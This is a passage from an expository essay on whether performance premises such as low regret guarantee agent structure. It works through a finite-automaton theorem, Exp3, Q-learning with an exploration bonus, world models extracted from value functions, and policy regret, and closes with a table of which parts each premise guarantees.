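The Dovetail researchers get from this bound to internal structure by assuming that every policy is a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads an encoded input one symbol at a time. Each state has an action attached, and the automaton takes the action of the state in which it finishes. If its performance outgrows that of every constant action, it isn't a lookup table, so there must be at least two actions that it takes on infinitely many inputs each. A machine with finitely many states can read inputs of unlimited length only by returning to states it has already visited. In a lookup table's simplest automaton, every long input ends in a single default state that the machine never leaves.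 Only that state's action is taken on infinitely many inputs, so a more robust policy needs at least two cycles. The two may overlap, since a single loop through states with different actions counts as both.

These cycles can be very simple. Suppose Eₙ contains every maze with up to n junctions in a row. A sign at each junction gives the correct door, and the other door leads to a dead end. The goal in each maze is to pass all its junctions. There are 2^k ways to place the signs in a maze with k junctions, so E₁₀ contains 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 mazes. The policy "always go left" succeeds in ten of them, and the policy "follow the sign" succeeds in all of them. If the encoding puts the current sign last, a two-state automaton can implement the second policy. It meets the theorem's premise without remembering earlier junctions, exploring or using its goal.

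Because the theorem compares only growth rates, it also doesn't apply to some good policies. If each new task were a single junction with a sign, and half of the signs pointed left, then "always go left" would succeed in half the tasks and "obey the sign" in all of them. Both totals would grow in proportion to n, so neither policy would count as more robust. The inequality in the proof still covers this case, because the lead of "obey the sign" over every constant action grows without limit, and no lookup table can have such a lead.

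The Dovetail researchers accept that two cycles are far from agent structure, and regard the theorem as a starting point. The theorem does show that a growing class of environments can exclude lookup tables without requiring the policy to learn. Altair hoped that a larger class would do this, and excluding lookup tables is also part of what people expect a premise about learning to achieve. In the theorem, though, the policy is given its goal and starting state, so there is nothing for it to learn.

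### Exp3

If each door's chance of reward stays the same, a robot can learn which door is better by averaging the rewards from each. *Exp3* ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") has a performance guarantee even if the rewards follow no pattern. Auer and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a short proof of the guarantee.

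There are K doors. On every visit each door has a loss between 0 and 1, and an opponent may choose these losses in any way. The robot observes only the loss behind the door it takes. It keeps one number Lᵢ for each door, starting at zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose door i with probability pᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−ηLₖ), where the sum covers all K doors.
2. Observe the loss ℓ behind that door.
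3. Add ℓ/pᵢ to Lᵢ, and leave the other numbers unchanged.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the visits on which the robot took another door. If it takes a door one time in ten, it multiplies each loss it finds there by ten, so on average the total grows as fast as if it had seen every loss. With η = √(2 ln K/(nK)), expected regret over n visits is at most

√(2nK ln K).

For two doors and 1,000 visits, η is about 0.026. If the robot first goes left and finds the room empty, its probability of going left falls from 0.5 to 0.487. Small changes like this keep its regret below 53. For a million visits, the limit is 1,665, or less than 0.002 per visit. No algorithm can do much better in general, because every algorithm has regret of at least √(nK)/20 for some set of rewards.

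The random choice is essential because an opponent facing any deterministic rule could always put the battery behind the door the robot won't open. The robot would never find a battery, even though one of the two doors would have held one on at least half the visits. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* notes that UCB, a later relative of Lai and Robbins's optimistic rules, can also have linear regret on some fixed sequences of rewards.

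The regret in this guarantee is the shortfall from the best single door, a lower standard than the best policy. Suppose the battery is on the left on odd visits and on the right on even ones. Over 1,000 visits, always choosing the same door yields 500 batteries, so Exp3 is guaranteed only about 450, whereas a robot that noticed the pattern would collect nearly all 1,000. Exp3 meets the premise of sublinear lifetime regret only if always choosing one particular door is the best policy, as in a bandit whose chances never change.

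Exp3 stores evidence and explores, but it has no planner. Whether it has a world model depends on the environment. If the doors' chances are fixed, Lᵢ/n estimates door i's average loss, and a bandit problem has nothing else to model. But Exp3's guarantee also covers sequences in which past losses don't help predict the next one, so the proof can't depend on accurate prediction. Exp3 also doesn't represent what it values, since it receives losses only as numbers.

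### Q-learning with an exploration bonus

A Q-learner, which keeps a value for each action in each state, can handle environments where its actions change its situation. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) that a version of Q-learning has sublinear regret in every finite environment that restarts after a fixed number of steps.

Their version adds a bonus for actions that the system has rarely tried. Suppose it takes action a in state x for the t-th time at a given step of the run, receives reward r and arrives in x′. It then sets

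Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + V(x′) + b],

where V(x′) is the highest value available from x′ at the next step, capped at H. The learning rate is α = (H + 1)/(H + t), and the bonus b shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The system always takes the action with the highest current value, and the bonus makes untried actions look attractive. For S states, A actions and T steps in total, regret grows like √(H⁴SAT), or √(H³SAT) with a more refined bonus, if we ignore logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee less than about √(H²SAT).

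Without the bonus, a Q-learner that explores with occasional random actions may have regret on the order of A^(H/2), which is about a million for two actions (A = 2) and runs of 40 steps (H = 40). *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) shows that with the bonus, regret grows only like log T if the best action in each state is better than the others by some minimum margin.

The restarts make this class of environments easier to learn in, because the effects of a mistake end with the run. Within this class, the Q-learner meets a demanding adaptive premise, since it identifies an unknown environment by exploring and eventually acts almost as well as possible. But it never predicts the next state or compares two courses of action.

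A Q-learner also stores much less than a system with a full table of transition probabilities. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the Q-learner keeps 2 million values and the same number of visit counts, while the full table would have 20 billion entries. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* defines a *model-free* algorithm as one whose memory grows at most in proportion to the number of states, whereas the memory of model-based algorithms often grows with the square of that number.

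### Do the values contain a model?

Some researchers think that a Q-learner has a world model after all, hidden in its values. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, starts from the equation that correct values satisfy. If action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). Rearranging gives

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a))/γ.

An observer who knows the reward and the discount factor γ can calculate the right-hand side and look for the state with that value.

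Suppose there are five rooms in a row, the robot earns 1 when it reaches the battery in room 5, and γ is 0.9. Rooms 1 to 4 then have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In room 2, going right has the value 0.81. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.9, the value of room 3, so the observer can infer that going right leads to room 3. If the values of every two states differ by more than 0.1, the observer still finds the right state as long as every estimated value is within about 0.024 of the true one.

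The method fails if two states have the same value. If the battery is in room 3, rooms 2 and 4 both have the value 1. The value of going right from room 1 then fits both an ordinary corridor, where that action leads to room 2, and one where it jumps to room 4. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) start from this problem and work out when the values determine the dynamics.

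In a finite deterministic environment, values for a single goal are enough to determine the transitions for almost every reward function, because equal values such as those of rooms 2 and 4 require an exact coincidence. Adding a little random noise to the rewards removes such coincidences. If transitions involve chance, one goal is usually not enough. Suppose three possible next states have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and an action has an expected next value of 0.5. The action may always lead to the middle state, or it may lead to each of the other two half the time. Each goal gives one such equation for each state and action. With as many goals as states, the equations determine all the probabilities for almost every choice of reward functions. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with only one reward function, some environments remain indistinguishable even to an observer who has the values of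 every policy at every discount factor.

The storage figures are consistent with this. In the deterministic case, a model needs about 13 bits per entry to specify which of 10,000 states comes next, and a single value can hold that much. In the random case, it needs thousands of probabilities per entry, which one value and one count can't hold at any ordinary precision. A Q-learner can therefore have sublinear regret even though its memory doesn't contain the dynamics in any form.

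Letcher and colleagues also extracted models from trained neural networks. Their method, *P-learning*, holds the network's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until it is consistent with them. One network had learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these were nearly optimal for goals the network had never practised, including reaching a given speed.

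Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method. In another task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from a network trained on positions and one trained on speeds. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the errors the two models share could also come from whatever the experiments had in common, including the extraction method. *General agents contain world models* raises a similar concern about supervised methods of finding models in activations, where it may be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the tool, or both.

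The Q-learner itself can also make little use of a model in its values. Suppose someone moves the battery from room 5 to room 1 after the robot has learned the corridor. When the robot first finds the battery again, its update improves only the value of the last step. The value of the step before that improves on the next run, and so on back along the corridor. A robot that planned with a map would know the way from every room as soon as it found the battery. An observer could recover the map from the old values, but the Q-learner has no procedure for doing so. Similarly, researchers had to extract the model from the network with the simulated arm and train new policies in that model.

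### Harder tasks for simple learners

A defender of the agent-structure conjecture may reply that these learners succeed only because their tasks are easy, and that they would fail at tasks with richer goals, delayed consequences or a demand for fast learning. Theorists have proved results about each of these three conditions.

Richer goals require a system to hold more information. Competence at goals with many steps determines the dynamics of a fixed environment, and so do exact values for enough one-step reward functions. But a Q-learner can still handle these goals by keeping a separate set of values for each one and using the set that matches the goal it receives. With 10,000 states and as many goals, it would store 20 billion values, as many as the table of transition probabilities. Rich goals therefore remove the Q-learner's saving in storage and ensure that an observer can find a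 model, but they don't make the system plan.

The basic form of Exp3 can do badly when actions have delayed consequences. Suppose the left door gives a reward of 0.6 and the right door gives 0.7, but both rewards drop by 0.5 if the robot went right on the previous visit. Always going left averages 0.6 per visit, and always going right averages 0.2. But on every visit the right door gives 0.1 more than the left, so Exp3 learns to go right. Over a million visits, its guarantee implies that it goes right at least 98% of the time and therefore averages only about 0.21 per visit.

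Exp3 nevertheless has low regret here by the usual definition, which compares its reward with what the other door would have given *after the same earlier choices*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret*, which compares the player's reward with what it would have received if it had taken the other door from the start. By this measure, Exp3's regret is about 0.39 per visit. Conversely, a robot that always goes left has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.1 on every visit. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some situations low regret of one kind means high regret of the other. A premise about regret therefore has to specify which kind.

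A small change repairs Exp3 if consequences last for a limited time. Arora and colleagues let the player keep to one door for a block of τ visits, then update once with the average result. If each choice affects at most the next m visits, policy regret over T visits is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the learner's ordinary regret bound for J steps, and τ is larger than m. In our example m is 1. With blocks of 100 visits and a million visits in total, this limit is about 26,750, or 0.027 per visit. The robot finds that blocks on the left pay about 0.6 and blocks on the right about 0.2, and it learns to go left without modelling the delay or planning around it. The benchmark is still a single door, however, so the result doesn't cover tasks that need different actions in different states. If consequences can last forever, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret, because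 the first choice may decide everything.

Fast learning comes closest to requiring a model. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, study *factored* environments, where many variables make up the state and each depends on only a few others. They define a model-free learner as one that sees the state only through the outputs of a given set of candidate functions, such as value functions. They construct a family of factored environments with runs of H steps, in which a model-free learner needs on the order of 2^H runs (about a billion when H is 30) to find a good policy, while a learner that chooses among candidate models needs a number polynomial in H.

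The result assumes that the model-based learner starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, while the model-free learner gets only the optimal policies and value functions for those candidates. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and remove the model-free learner's disadvantage. In small environments, where the functions include every possible table of values, their definition of a model-free learner restricts nothing. The theorem therefore shows that one kind of learner without a model is too slow in some structured environments, but it doesn't prove that every fast learner has a model and a planner.

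### Parts that the premises can guarantee

The table below pairs each premise with a simple system that meets it. The last row covers AIQI, which Kim and Lee used to extend learning from predicted reward to far more general environments.

| Premise | System that meets it | Memory of evidence | Exploration | Prediction | Planning | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret over 20 visits | Table of all histories | Full record | Yes | None | None | None |
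| Success that outgrows every constant action's | Obey the sign | None | None | None | None | None |
| Sublinear regret in bandits | Exp3 | One total per door | Yes | Average loss at most | None | None |
| Sublinear regret in environments that restart | Q-learning with a bonus | Values and counts | Yes | Future reward | None | None separate from the values |
| Near-optimality in the limit | AIQI | Full record | Yes | Future reward | None | None separate from the predictions |

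A "none" in the table means the premise can't guarantee that part. For the other entries, we need a separate argument to show that the premise guarantees the part, because another system might meet the same premise without it. There is such an argument for memory. If the domain is hidden and the environment keeps no record of the past, any information about the domain has to be in the system's memory, as Yamin and colleagues emphasise. Exploration follows from sublinear regret only if the system has to try an option to learn about it, and the robot with the running count didn't have to.

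The case for prediction is weaker. Nayebi's theorem derives predictive memory from low average regret, but its tasks are bets on future observations. When the task is only to collect reward, a Q-learner can succeed by predicting only future reward.

No adaptive premise in the table guarantees planning, because a system can store the results of earlier experience or calculation and look them up. Represented goals are even harder to infer, because an evaluator measures regret against a reward function the evaluator chose, and a system can score well without any part that represents that reward. The numbers a Q-learner stores combine information about the reward with information about how the world works, so it has to relearn them when the reward changes.
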